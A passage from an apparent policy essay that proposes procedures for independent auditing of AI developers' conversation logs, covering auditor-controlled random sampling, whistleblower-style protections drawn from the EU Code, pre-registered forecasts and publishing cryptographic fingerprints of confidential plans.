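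3. The auditor supplies a random number, and software uses it to draw the sample. The developer therefore can't choose favourable conversations.
4. The auditor checks that the conversations from the first step are on the list. If some are missing, the frame is incomplete.
5. Reviewers under a confidentiality agreement label part of the sample on the developer's premises, which gives an independent estimate of the grader's errors.

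The arrangement needs a rule that prevents the developer from suppressing an unwelcome result. The EU Code already has one for outside evaluators who test models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the Code guarantees access to models and their reasoning, not to logs. Extending the same protection to log audits would be a modest change. Partnership on AI has asked for more detail on external evaluations in future versions of the Code.

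If a developer registers forecasts before release, as OpenAI tried with GPT-5.4, outsiders can check its predictions without seeing any conversations. The registration should fix the sampling frame, the grader, the scoring rule and the date the developer will publish the outcome. The developer still measures that outcome itself, so an audited sample would make the test much stronger.

A company that wants to keep its plan confidential until release can publish the plan's fingerprint on the day the plan is written. Watanabe and Nakayashiki stored their plan in a private repository, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify its date. Publishing a fingerprint would have taken almost no effort and would have let outsiders verify the date once the exact file was released.
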